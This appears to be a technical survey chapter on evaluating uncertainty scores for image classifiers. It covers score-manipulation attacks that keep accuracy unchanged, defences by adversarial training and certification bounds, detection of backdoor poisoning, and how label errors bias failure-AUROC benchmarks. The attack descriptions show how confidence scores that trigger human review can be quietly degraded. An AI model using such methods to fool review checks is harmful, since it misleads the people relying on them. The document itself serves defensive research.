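A score attacker adds a change d, at most ε in size, to an input x to make the uncertainty score U(x + d) as low or as high as possible. To keep accuracy the same, the attacker must also leave the predicted class unchanged.

Reversing the order of two confidence scores can take a much smaller change than causing a misclassification. In the one-feature classifier used earlier to illustrate feature noise, the log-odds of the second class are 8x. Of two points in that class, the classifier gets the one at x = 0.5 right with confidence 0.982 and the one at x = −0.4 wrong with confidence 0.961. To make the first prediction wrong, an attacker has to move the point by more than 0.5, past the boundary at zero. Moving both points down by only 0.06 gives the wrong prediction the higher confidence, 0.975 against 0.971. A score attack can also succeed partially,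 since every such reversal lowers the failure AUROC, while an attempted misclassification that stops short of the boundary leaves accuracy unchanged.

In the earlier example of ten predictions, the errors had confidence ranks 4, 8 and 10. Suppose an attacker rearranges the same ten confidences so that the errors have ranks 1, 2 and 3.

| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
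| Mean confidence | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Failure AUROC | 0.76 | 0 |
| AUGRC | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| AURC | 0.153 | 0.629 |

A user who accepts only the three most confident predictions now gets three errors instead of none, even though accuracy and mean confidence are unchanged.

### Score attacks on ImageNet classifiers

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, came close to this worst case on real networks. Their attacker raises the confidence of wrong predictions and lowers that of correct ones without changing the predicted class. This requires the true labels or a good substitute for them. They used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the AURC of plain softmax confidence when the attacker knows the network. For an error rate e, the AURC is e if predictions are ranked at random and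 e(1 − ln e) if they are ranked in the worst possible order.

| Network | No attack | Random order | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | Worst possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50 | 0.070 | 0.240 | 0.269 | 0.555 | 0.582 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 0.069 | 0.223 | 0.292 | 0.553 | 0.558 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.090 | 0.282 | 0.377 | 0.625 | 0.638 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.067 | 0.229 | 0.261 | 0.522 | 0.566 |
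| VGG16 | 0.081 | 0.265 | 0.362 | 0.572 | 0.617 |

Even at the smaller budget, every network ranks its predictions worse than chance. At the larger budget, EfficientNet is still 77.7% accurate, but almost all of the most confident fifth of its predictions are wrong.

Ordinary image files store brightness in 256 steps of about 0.004 each, so saving an image would erase a change of 0.0005, the smaller budget. Results at that budget apply to an attacker who can alter the numbers just before they enter the network. The larger budget is slightly more than one step.

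Galil and El-Yaniv also tested an attacker who doesn't know the network and uses ten substitute networks instead. At ε = 0.005, the AURC rose to 0.437 for ResNet50 but only to between 0.185 and 0.237 for the other four networks, still better than random order. The difference is probably because the substitutes were all ResNet50 models. At ε = 0.05, all five networks were worse than random order.

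More elaborate scores gave limited protection. For MobileNetV2 with Monte Carlo dropout, AURC rose from 0.094 to 0.588 when the attacker targeted the dropout entropy, and to 0.623 when the attacker targeted plain confidence with dropout switched off. The error rate of *SelectiveNet*, a network with a trained reject option, rose from 0.67% to about 8% on the CIFAR-10 images it accepted. Ensembles helped mainly against small perturbations. At ε = 0.0005, AURC was 0.134 for an ensemble of ten ResNet50 networks and 0.269 for a single network, but at ε = 0.005 it was 0.511 for the ensemble and 0.555 for the single network.

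### Overconfidence and underconfidence

In 2023, Ledda and colleagues distinguished two kinds of attack on uncertainty scores. An *overconfidence attack* lowers the uncertainty, so that people accept predictions they should have checked. An *underconfidence attack* raises it, so that people have to check far too many predictions. In both, the attacker pushes the uncertainty in the same direction for every input and doesn't need the true labels.

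Such an attack can be harmful even if it preserves the ranking. In the earlier cost example, an accepted error costs 1, a review costs 0.2, and the user reviews every prediction with confidence below 0.8, for a total cost of 1.8. If an attacker raises all ten confidences above 0.8 without changing their order, failure AUROC stays at 0.76, but the user reviews nothing and the total cost rises to 3.0. If the attacker instead lowers all ten below 0.8, the user reviews everything, at a total cost of 2.0.

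The 2023 experiments covered only overconfidence attacks, mostly on CIFAR-10. Attacks that only reinforced the class the network already preferred lowered uncertainty more than attacks that also tried to cause an error. Deep ensembles were the least robust method. At the largest budget, the variance among an ensemble's members fell to the order of 10⁻⁶, compared with 10⁻⁴ for networks trained with dropout. This result and Galil and El-Yaniv's 2021 result can both be right, although they seem to conflict, because the 2021 study measured how uncertainty ranks images, whereas the 2023 comparison measured the level of uncertainty. If the variance shrinks by the same factor for every image, the ranking doesn't change.

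Ledda and colleagues mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 unfamiliar images from CIFAR-100 and attacked the unfamiliar ones. Under strong perturbation, rejecting images by score removed familiar images before unfamiliar ones. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) reports similar damage in a small Bayesian neural network for MNIST, with a probability distribution for each weight. Even small changes to the images shifted the network's entropy enough to undermine the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

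### Adversarial training as a defence

*Adversarial training* is the standard defence against misclassification attacks. It repeatedly searches for small changes to images that raise the network's loss, then trains the network on the altered images. It is unclear whether this also protects the score.

Galil and El-Yaniv tested one EfficientNet trained with adversarial examples and concluded that it gained no significant robustness. The results at the larger budget support this, with an AURC of 0.570 for that network and 0.553 for the ordinary one. At ε = 0.0005, however, its AURC rose from 0.073 to 0.145, while the ordinary network's rose from 0.069 to 0.292, so the training reduced the increase by about two thirds.

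Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, reached a more favourable conclusion from 23 adversarially trained models. Their theoretical argument concerns two classes. If the true probability of a class is z and an attacker can shift the model's output by β, the best output for the model is

z − β(2z − 1).

For z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, this gives 0.82, so the model is less confident than it would be without an attacker. An overconfidence attack therefore starts from a higher uncertainty. An underconfidence attack also becomes harder, because uncertainty for two classes is highest at the decision boundary, which adversarial training makes harder to reach. The proof assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, which real training may not do.

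The experiments measured the *uncertainty span*, the distance between the lowest and highest entropy an attacker can reach for an image. On CIFAR-10, the average span ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 out of a possible 2.30, excluding one model whose result was considered unreliable. On ImageNet, it ranged from 1.35 to 2.27 out of a possible 6.91. Most models were underconfident before the attack, and only five of the 15 CIFAR-10 models and four of the eight ImageNet models became overconfident on average under attack.

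This is encouraging, but all 23 models had adversarial training, so there is no ordinary network to compare their spans with. A small span also isn't always a good sign, since even a constant score has a span of zero. The CIFAR-10 model with the smallest reliable span classified 86% of clean images correctly, but its mean confidence was only about 0.47. Ledda and colleagues' 2024 study did not measure how well entropy ranked errors after the attacks. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) reports a less favourable case, in which perturbations aimed at entropy appeared to exploit weak calibration in an adversarially trained model that was nominally robust to standard attacks.

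Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) measured the ranking in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with several forms of adversarial training, each with three random seeds, and tested them with AutoAttack, a standard collection of misclassification attacks. They also proposed EV-AT, which trains an evidential network to give similar outputs for clean and attacked images. Here are the results for five methods on CIFAR-10 with basic image augmentation and a budget of 8/255. The failure AUROC is calculated from each method's accuracy and AUGRC, using the relation that Traub and colleagues derived.

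| Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | AUGRC, clean | AUGRC, attacked | Failure AUROC, clean | Failure AUROC, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain adversarial training | 85.1% | 51.6% | 0.028 | 0.123 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| AT-AWP | 85.3% | 53.6% | 0.030 | 0.116 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.9% | 55.9% | 0.036 | 0.113 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 0.035 | 0.113 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
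| EV-AT | 88.2% | 55.4% | 0.022 | 0.107 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

The results support the benchmark's main claim that higher accuracy under attack doesn't reliably mean a better ranking of errors. IKL-AT is 4.6 points more accurate under attack than plain adversarial training, but its failure AUROC is lower on both clean and attacked images. EV-AT has the best AUGRC, but its advantage over plain adversarial training comes from accuracy, since the two rank errors about equally well.

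In the table, every method separates correct predictions from incorrect ones better under attack than without it, and AUGRC rises only because accuracy falls so far. This does not fit Sournac and colleagues' claim that uncertainty no longer separates the two under attack. IKL-AT and TRADES-AWP, which they single out as weak on AUGRC under attack, have the best values among the older methods in their own results. Some confident errors remain, however. With a different augmentation, a user of TRADES-AWP who wanted at most 5% errors among accepted predictions could accept only 26% of the attacked images, although the network classified about half of all attacked images correctly.

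### Attacks that ignore the score

Failure AUROC may be high under AutoAttack because a misclassification attack succeeds as soon as an image crosses the decision boundary, and uncertainty is high just past that boundary. Ledda and colleagues observed in 2023 that if such an attack continues, uncertainty rises at first, then falls as the image moves deeper into the wrong class. Whether a score predicts the error therefore depends on where the attack stops.

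This may be why two studies got opposite results. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) tested a landmine classifier with two standard misclassification attacks. Uncertainty was higher on the attacked images, which the paper presents as evidence that the score flags unreliable predictions. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions, on 16 datasets with adversarial changes of at most 1/255. On most datasets, both accuracy and entropy fell, so the model made more mistakes while becoming more confident.

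Even a consistent rise in uncertainty under a misclassification attack would not show that a score is robust. A robust score must hold up under the worst perturbation within the budget, and the attack isn't optimized to find the perturbation that is worst for the score. The test can therefore show that a score is vulnerable, but it can't rule out a more damaging perturbation within the same budget.

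An early detector of adversarial images rejected CIFAR-10 images when the model's output had high variance under dropout. It caught 96% of adversarial examples, with a 1% false alarm rate. A later attack that took the variance into account evaded the detector 98% of the time, but it needed notably large changes to the images.

Attacking the score directly isn't always a sufficient test either. In the dropout and SelectiveNet experiments at the larger budget, attacks on plain confidence did more damage than attacks on the score. The unreliable model in the 2024 study had the smallest span, 0.149, but its architecture is known to make gradient-based searches fail. A test should therefore include attacks on the score, attacks on the confidence behind it, and at least one attack that doesn't rely on the model's gradients.

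### Bounds on how far confidence can move

*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) derives mathematical limits on how bad calibration can become under any change within a given budget, so the limits don't depend on particular attacks. The bound is analytic for the Brier score and approximate for expected calibration error (ECE).

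Suppose somebody has proved that no allowed change can move any of the ten confidences by more than 0.05 or alter a predicted class. In the worst case for the Brier score, every correct prediction's confidence falls by 0.05 and every wrong one's rises by 0.05, which raises the score from 0.191 to 0.225. ECE is harder to bound because a small change can also move a prediction into another bin.

The same limit protects the ranking much less. In this worst case, failure AUROC drops from 0.76 to 0.52 because many correct and wrong predictions have similar confidences. Ranking therefore needs its own bound, separate from the one on calibration.

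Sournac and colleagues prove that if an attack on an evidential network changes the logarithm of each output parameter by at most ρ, each class probability changes by a factor of at most e^(2ρ). For ρ = 0.1 the factor is 1.22, so a confidence of 0.80 stays between 0.65 and 0.98. The same condition also limits the change in the *odds* of the class to that factor, which gives a much narrower range of 0.77 to 0.83.

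They also use a known limit on entropy. If an attack moves a share δ of the probability between classes, the entropy changes by at most

δ ln(C − 1) − δ ln δ − (1 − δ) ln(1 − δ),

where C is the number of classes. For ten classes and δ = 0.05, this is 0.31. If an image's entropy is further than that from the rejection threshold, the attack can't change whether the user accepts the prediction.

These limits depend on how much the network's outputs change, but an attacker's budget restricts how much the pixels change. EV-AT encourages small output changes during training but doesn't guarantee that they stay below any particular ρ. The results explain why the training might work but don't certify a trained network.

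All such bounds also take the model as given. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) proves that a model's owner can always construct a network that has artificially low confidence on chosen inputs but still classifies them correctly. Limiting changes to the input does not prevent this.

### One score for training labels and predictions

Poisoning requires a different kind of check, because the network may have learned to make the wrong prediction with high confidence. *Verify your Labels! Trustworthy Predictions and Datasets via Confidence Scores* (Krauß, Stang and Dmitrienko, 2024) proposes LabelTrust, a score that rates whether an image and a label belong together. It applies to both training labels and the predictions of a finished model.

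1. An expert picks a few images per class and confirms that they are clean and have the right labels.
2. A separate network trains on pairs of these images and learns to tell whether both belong to the same class.
3. To check a new image with a label, one pairs it with the expert's images of that class. The average output, between 0 and 1, is the score.

Because this network trains only on verified images, it doesn't learn the attacker's pattern. An image of a 3 with a planted patch and the label "7" still looks different from the verified sevens. In the PaTAS backdoor test, statistics computed from poisoned images lacked this protection.

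Krauß and colleagues planted a backdoor in 5,625 of the 60,000 MNIST training images. A network trained on all 60,000 had 98.4% accuracy on clean test images, and the backdoor worked every time. They then removed every image that scored below 0.99 and retrained the network, using more verified images in each round.

| Verified images per class | Poisoned images missed | Clean images removed | Accuracy after retraining | Backdoor success |
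| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9 | 16,667 | 93.0% | 3.4% |
| 15 | 17 | 13,193 | 92.5% | 8.8% |
| 20 | 37 | 7,210 | 94.3% | 50.7% |
| 25 | 34 | 7,371 | 97.6% | 20.6% |
| 30 | 16 | 7,364 | 96.9% | 2.7% |
| 35 | 10 | 4,366 | 98.1% | 6.8% |

In the third row, the score caught 99.3% of the poisoned images, yet the backdoor still worked half the time. The 37 missed images were less than 0.1% of the data that remained. Detection rates that look almost identical can therefore lead to very different errors, so a test of a poisoning score has to include retraining and measuring the backdoor. (The expert verified 350 images by the last round, which is 0.58% of the dataset and not the 0.0058% that the paper states.)

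When used to score predictions, LabelTrust gave much lower scores to errors caused by a backdoor (0.005 on average) than to ordinary errors on clean images (0.30). Krauß and colleagues left correct predictions out of this experiment, so it doesn't provide a failure AUROC. With ten verified images per class, 13.8% of correctly labelled test images also scored below 0.01. On clean data with 1.6% errors, at most about 11% of the predictions flagged at that threshold would therefore be wrong, even if the score caught every mistake.

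LabelTrust makes the strong assumptions that the verified images are clean and cover the variety within each class. It is not meant to find *clean-label* poisoning, where the attacker adds a pattern to images of the target class but keeps their correct labels. It caught only 4.6% of such images in the training data, although it later flagged the resulting wrong predictions.

Krauß and colleagues also assume that attackers can't adapt to the score, because they can't access the verified images or the network trained on them. Secrecy makes an attack harder, but Galil and El-Yaniv used substitute networks to damage the scores of models whose inner workings were unknown to the attacker. It is unknown whether LabelTrust would withstand a similar attack, because none of the poisoning in its tests was adapted to the score.

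## What a benchmark result can and cannot show

Every failure AUROC depends on the test labels, because they determine which predictions count as errors. It also depends on how many errors there are, how many networks the experimenters trained, and how closely the damage in the test resembles that in real use.

### Wrong labels in the test set

Suppose a two-class model makes 10,000 predictions and 2% of them are wrong. Suppose also that 3% of the test labels are wrong, independently of the model's mistakes. A wrong label makes a correct prediction count as an error and, because there are only two classes, makes a wrong prediction count as correct.

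| | Prediction really right | Prediction really wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded as an error | 294 | 194 |
| Recorded as a success | 9,506 | 6 |

Of the 488 recorded errors, 194 are true errors (a share of p1 = 0.398), so most of the recorded errors are actually correct predictions. Of the 9,512 recorded successes, 6 are true errors (a share of p0 = 0.0006).

The observed AUROC compares a random recorded error with a random recorded success. Let A be the true failure AUROC, and suppose the score depends on whether the prediction is correct but not on whether the label is correct.

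- With probability p1(1 − p0), both records are accurate, and the recorded error has the higher uncertainty with probability A.
- With probability (1 − p1)p0, both records are false, and the recorded error has the higher uncertainty with probability 1 − A.
- Otherwise both predictions are right or both are wrong, and the chance is one half.

Adding up the cases gives

observed AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(p1 − p0).

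For A = 0.95 this is 0.68, so an excellent score looks mediocre. A weaker score with A = 0.90 would get 0.66. The two scores keep their order, but the gap between them shrinks from 0.05 to 0.02.

Severity sweeps have a further problem. If noise raises the model's error rate from 2% to 20% and A stays at 0.95, the observed value rises from 0.68 to 0.90, because real errors now outnumber the false ones. The score seems to get much better under noise although its ranking hasn't changed. (This can't explain why failure AUROC rose under attack in the CIFAR-10 results of Sournac and colleagues. At CIFAR-10's low rate of wrong labels, a true value of 0.98 would drop only to about 0.97 on clean images, and they had 0.87 or less.)

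The formula also holds for more than two classes if one counts p1 and p0 directly. Its assumption about the score can fail, because wrong labels are often on ambiguous images, where confidence is low anyway. The observed AUROC is then higher than the formula predicts.

### How many test labels are wrong

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten test sets of images, text and audio. Confident learning flagged suspicious labels, and five people reviewed each flagged example (or a sample of them, for the two largest datasets). A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. The estimate is a lower limit because nobody reviewed the examples that weren't flagged.

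More thorough audits have found more label errors. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with suggestions from several models. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, twice the earlier figure. A third of the images showed objects from several classes, and 3.8% showed none of the thousand classes. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared these labels with an older relabelling of the same images. The two agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of the images, so even the audits contain considerable error. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audited a collection of scanned documents that researchers use to test document classifiers.

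| Test set | Wrong labels, 2021 | Wrong labels, later count | Source of later count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.15% | | |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.54% | 0.8% | Guo |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.85% | | |
| ImageNet | 5.83% | about 12% | Volkov and colleagues |
| Newsgroup posts | 1.09% | | |
| IMDB film reviews | 2.90% | | |
| Amazon reviews | 3.90% | | |
| RVL-CDIP documents | | about 10.5% | *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* |

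Benchmarks that reuse ImageNet's images, such as its corrupted version ImageNet-C, inherit its wrong labels. In object detection, the usual labeling error is an object left unlabeled. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found 9.2% more objects in the validation images of Pascal VOC than the original annotators had marked. Scoring against the original annotations would therefore count at least 8% of a perfect detector's detections as false alarms.

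Wrong labels are also more common among the recorded errors, where they most distort a failure AUROC. Guo found wrong labels on 11.1% of the ImageNet validation images, but on 28% of the images counted as errors for ResNet-50, a standard network. Among the images counted as errors for all 66 classifiers in one group, the share was 61%.

Label errors can distort a failure AUROC while barely changing accuracy. Guo rescored the best of 103 classifiers on part of ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that an earlier model could not classify, accepting only classes that new annotators had found in the image. The rescoring showed that 26% of the recorded errors were correct and 13% of the recorded successes were wrong. These changes nearly cancelled out, so accuracy only rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. With the corresponding values of p1 = 0.74 and p0 = 0.13, the formula turns a true failure AUROC of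 0.95 into 0.77.

A model can also learn the labelling mistakes. A published accuracy of 98.8% on RVL-CDIP leaves 1.2% recorded errors. If 10.5% of the test labels are wrong, the model must have reproduced the wrong label on at least 9.3% of the pages, so its real error rate is at least 9.3%. The benchmark counts nearly all of these errors as correct predictions, so a confidence score is rated better if it is high on them.

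In the two-class example, checking the 488 recorded errors by hand would bring the observed AUROC back to 0.95, with about a twentieth of the work of checking all 10,000 labels. For a model like the one on RVL-CDIP, this check would miss almost all the wrong labels, so it should also include a random sample of the recorded successes.

The check should also cover all the recorded errors, not just the suspicious ones. The corrections in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a revised set of questions about long documents, come from questions that one system answered confidently but scored zero on. The revisers point out that this leaves the error rate of the whole benchmark unmeasured. Selecting questions this way also makes a confidence score look better than it would after a full check, because it removes confident mistakes from the record but leaves false errors with low confidence in place.

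None of these audits reports failure AUROC before and after label correction. They do show that the ranking of classifiers by accuracy is fairly stable under correction, with a Kendall's τ of 0.93 on the relabelled part of ImageNet-Hard. It is not known whether the ranking of uncertainty scores is equally stable, and the near-cancellation in accuracy is a reason to doubt it.

### Few errors

A failure AUROC from 1,000 predictions with 10 errors can be imprecise even though it uses 9,900 pairs, because every pair contains one of the same 10 errors. If one of those errors moves from the top of the uncertainty ranking to the bottom, the AUROC drops by 0.1.

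Hanley and McNeil gave an approximate standard error in 1982. For W wrong and R right predictions,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (W − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (R − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] / (W × R).

With W = 10, R = 990 and A = 0.9, the standard error is 0.065. The usual 95% interval would run from 0.77 to 1.03, but AUROC cannot exceed 1, so resampling the predictions gives a better interval here.

| Predictions | Errors | Standard error at A = 0.9 |
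| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.065 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.065 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.021 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.015 |

Adding correct predictions hardly reduces the standard error. Getting it down to 0.01 takes roughly 430 incorrect predictions. A model that is wrong 2% of the time would need more than 21,000 test cases to produce that many, about twice the size of the MNIST test set.

Comparisons between two scores are more precise when both rate the same predictions, because an unlucky set of errors affects both. If the two estimates correlate at 0.9, the standard error of their difference is about 0.03 in the first row, compared with 0.09 for separate test sets. A difference of 0.02 between two scores on 10 errors is still too small to distinguish from chance.

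Models make more errors on harder test sets, but those sets can also contain more wrong labels. Under the new annotation, 32% of the ImageNet images in ImageNet-Hard had no correct label. ImageNet-A also consists of images that a model misclassified, but people then selected the clear ones, and Guo's single annotator found wrong labels on about 10% of a sample, no more than in ImageNet itself.

Guo also started from 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 for which both relabellings found only the labelled class. Other models were right on 44% of these. At A = 0.9, they give the same standard error as 10,000 MNIST images with 2% errors. But the 444 images are a very unusual selection, so a score that ranks errors well on them may not do so on ordinary photographs.

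### Seventy-five conditions on one network

A study that uses all 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C at all 5 severities can report 75 results. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) did this for scores from conformal prediction. It uses all error levels at once, rather than one fixed level such as the 20% in the earlier noise tests. One of its scores averages the logarithm of the conformal list's length over all levels.

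This score had a higher mean AUROC than plain entropy for telling corrupted images from clean ones in all 75 conditions, by 0.3 percentage points on average. All 75 conditions use one trained network and the same 10,000 photographs, so something peculiar to that network could give this score the higher AUROC every time. The results therefore cannot be treated as 75 independent tosses of a fair coin, for which the probability of such a run would be less than one in 10²². Chau and colleagues say that the conditions "are not independent experimental replicates" and that their standard errors leave out the variation between separately trained networks.

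A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If the results of any two conditions have a correlation r across retrained networks, n conditions are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. For n = 75 this is about 9 at r = 0.1 and about 2 at r = 0.5. Nobody can estimate r from a single network. The solution is to train several, average the 75 differences within each, and treat each average as one observation.

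The 75 results still show that, for this network at least, the advantage is not limited to a single corruption or to the strongest noise.

### Random flips and human mistakes

Most experiments on wrong labels create them by changing correct labels at random. People make more systematic mistakes, such as labeling a cat as a dog. At the same rate of wrong labels, the two kinds of noise can have quite different effects on an uncertainty score.

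Suppose 40% of the labels in a ten-class problem are wrong and a network learns the resulting label shares exactly. If the errors are random flips, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 and each of the other nine 0.044. If people always confuse the correct class with one particular other class, the correct class still gets 0.6 but the other class gets 0.4. Accuracy and confidence are the same in both cases, but the entropy is 2.24 bits in the first and 0.97 in the second. An entropy threshold set using random flips would therefore be far too high for these human mistakes.

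Researchers can test this on real labelling mistakes with CIFAR-10N, which has new labels from three annotators for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Zhou and colleagues used its human labels, about 40% of them wrong, in a 2023 experiment. They trained the plain network and DUQ, which measures uncertainty by distance to class centres. These are the results on corrupted test images.

| Training labels | Plain network: error rate | Plain network: entropy | DUQ: error rate | DUQ: entropy |
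| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 25.0% | 0.384 | 31.4% | 0.829 |
| Human | 36.0% | 2.172 | 53.0% | 1.563 |

Between DUQ and the plain network, the one with more errors also has the higher entropy when the original labels are used. With human labels, DUQ has far more errors than the plain network but lower entropy, so comparing them by entropy would favour the wrong one. Zhou and colleagues did not train on labels flipped at random at the same 40% rate, so it isn't clear whether the human pattern of mistakes caused the reversal or whether any labels with that many errors would have.

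Goswami and colleagues compared label-quality scores under different kinds of artificial noise. They tested their four detectors with uniform label flips and with class-dependent noise, in which the probability of a mistake depends on the true class. The F1 scores (times 100) on PenDigits, a set of handwritten digits recorded as pen movements, were as follows.

| Detector | Uniform noise | Class-dependent noise |
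| --- | --- | --- |
| CINCER | 89.0 | 44.9 |
| AUM | 75.8 | 46.7 |
| SimiFeat | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| Confident learning | 23.1 | 53.5 |

On PenDigits, the best detector under uniform noise ranked last under the other kind of noise, while the worst rose to second. Part of this change may come from a difference in the share of changed labels, which affects this version of F1. PenDigits is an extreme case, and across all 16 datasets SimiFeat came first most often under both kinds of noise. But anyone who had tested only on PenDigits with uniform noise would have picked the wrong detector for the other kind.

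Artificial noise still has advantages. Goswami and colleagues note that checking only the labels a detector flagged measures its precision but not its recall, because nobody looks at the wrong labels it missed. An experimenter who flipped the labels has a complete list of them and can measure both. Flipping also lets the experimenter set the share of wrong labels to exactly 0%, 10% or 30% while holding everything else constant, which no natural dataset allows. It also makes possible the crossed designs that separate a real effect from circularity.

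The experimenter's list of wrong labels is complete only if the original labels were all correct. Suppose 3% were already wrong and the experimenter flips another 2%. A perfect detector would flag both groups, but about 60% of its flags would count as false alarms because the original errors aren't on the list. This hardly matters on MNIST, but it does on ImageNet, where more of the original labels are wrong.

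### Generated corruptions and new photographs

Chau and colleagues also ran their scores on CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs that other researchers had collected to resemble CIFAR-10. The photographs had no added noise. Here are the AUROCs (times 100) of six of the eight threshold-free scores for telling shifted images from the original ones.

| Score | CIFAR-10-C, 75 conditions | CIFAR-10.1 |
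| --- | --- | --- |
| Average log list length | 68.93 | 60.08 |
| Range of compatible entropies | 68.85 | 60.17 |
| Sum of p-values except the largest | 68.76 | 59.84 |
| Entropy | 68.63 | 59.90 |
| Second-largest probability | 68.60 | 60.13 |
| Plain confidence | 68.55 | 59.89 |

Kendall's τ between the two columns is 0.20, so the order on generated corruptions is a poor guide to the order on new photographs. On the new photographs, the third score drops to last place and the second-largest probability rises from fifth to second. But the scores in each column differ by less than 0.4 points, and some of the orderings on CIFAR-10.1 could easily be due to chance. The scores therefore appear nearly equivalent on both kinds of shift, and the best one on CIFAR-10-C can't be assumed to be the best on other data.

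Chau and colleagues measured error ranking separately from corruption detection. They rejected up to 90% of the predictions and averaged the accuracy of those that remained along the way. On ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs for the ImageNet classes, the log-length score reached 88.1% and plain confidence 86.9%. On CIFAR-100 the two did equally well. With three other ways of computing the conformal p-values, plain confidence beat all five new scores in all seven combinations of dataset and model.

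The ImageNetV2 result is the most interesting of these because the shift is natural. However, Guo found that 27% of the ImageNetV2 images that a ResNet-50 gets wrong are mislabelled, so some of the 1.2-point gap may reflect how the scores treat mislabelled images. Repeating the comparison with corrected labels would take fairly little effort.

### What small tests leave open for large models

MNIST is small, easy and almost free of wrong labels. It suits tests of a mechanism, such as whether a trust value falls when labels get worse. If a score fails on MNIST, that also refutes any claim that it works everywhere. But several things change with larger models and datasets, and results on MNIST can't show in which direction.

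A model's size can affect what it learns from wrong labels. In the 2021 audit, larger ImageNet networks matched the original labels of mislabelled test images more often than smaller ones did, but matched the corrected labels less often. The larger networks had learned the systematic labelling mistakes more thoroughly. If wrong labels became about 6% more common in the test set, the small ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 in accuracy on the corrected labels. A score that detects label noise in a small network, because the network fits it poorly, may miss it in a large network that fits it easily.

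A benchmark's labels can understate the accuracy of models that never trained on them. With the new ImageNet labels, accuracy rose by up to 1.2% for networks trained on ImageNet but by 5–6% for multimodal language models, perhaps because the language models had not learned the patterns in the original labels. If so, the original labels would also make the language models' uncertainty scores appear less reliable, and comparing the two kinds of model would be unfair to the language models.

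Free-text answers may have no fixed label. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* uses a language model to judge whether an answer is right, and describes the choice of judge as a free parameter of the metric. Human reference answers can also be unreliable. Among 50,000 questions about pictures from the VQA v2 benchmark, 19% had an official answer that fewer than half of the ten annotators had given. Among the questions that six vision-language models all got wrong, the share was 66%. A high uncertainty score on such a question may be appropriate, whatever the official answer is.

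Testing the tracking claim also requires training many networks. Training ten small networks on MNIST at each of five flip rates takes an afternoon, but almost nobody has the compute to train a large language model 50 times, and methods such as PaTAS make each run slower. Results for large models will therefore mostly concern ranking within one model and provide little direct evidence of how a score responds to different amounts of bad training data.

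### Evidence and permitted conclusions

| Evidence | Conclusion it permits | Still open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High AUROC for telling damaged inputs from clean ones | The score reacts to this kind of damage | Whether it ranks errors |
| High failure AUROC on pooled clean and damaged data | The score is useful for this particular mixture | Whether it beats severity alone |
| High failure AUROC within each severity, with hundreds of errors and checked labels | The score ranks this model's errors on this data | Other networks and other kinds of damage |
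| Trust follows the error rate when the experimenter supplies the annotations | The method passes on correct annotations | Whether anyone could obtain them in practice |
| One score beats another in all 75 conditions on one network | The advantage doesn't depend on a single corruption | Whether it would recur after retraining |
| A label score finds random flips | It finds scattered mistakes | Systematic human mistakes, and any gain from cleaning |
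| Errors get high uncertainty under a standard misclassification attack | The score catches errors from that attack | Attacks aimed at the score |
| A score fails in one well-run small test | It does not work everywhere | How often it works |
| The same ranking result on several retrained networks and several natural shifts | The score probably ranks errors for similar models and data | Much larger models, and attackers |
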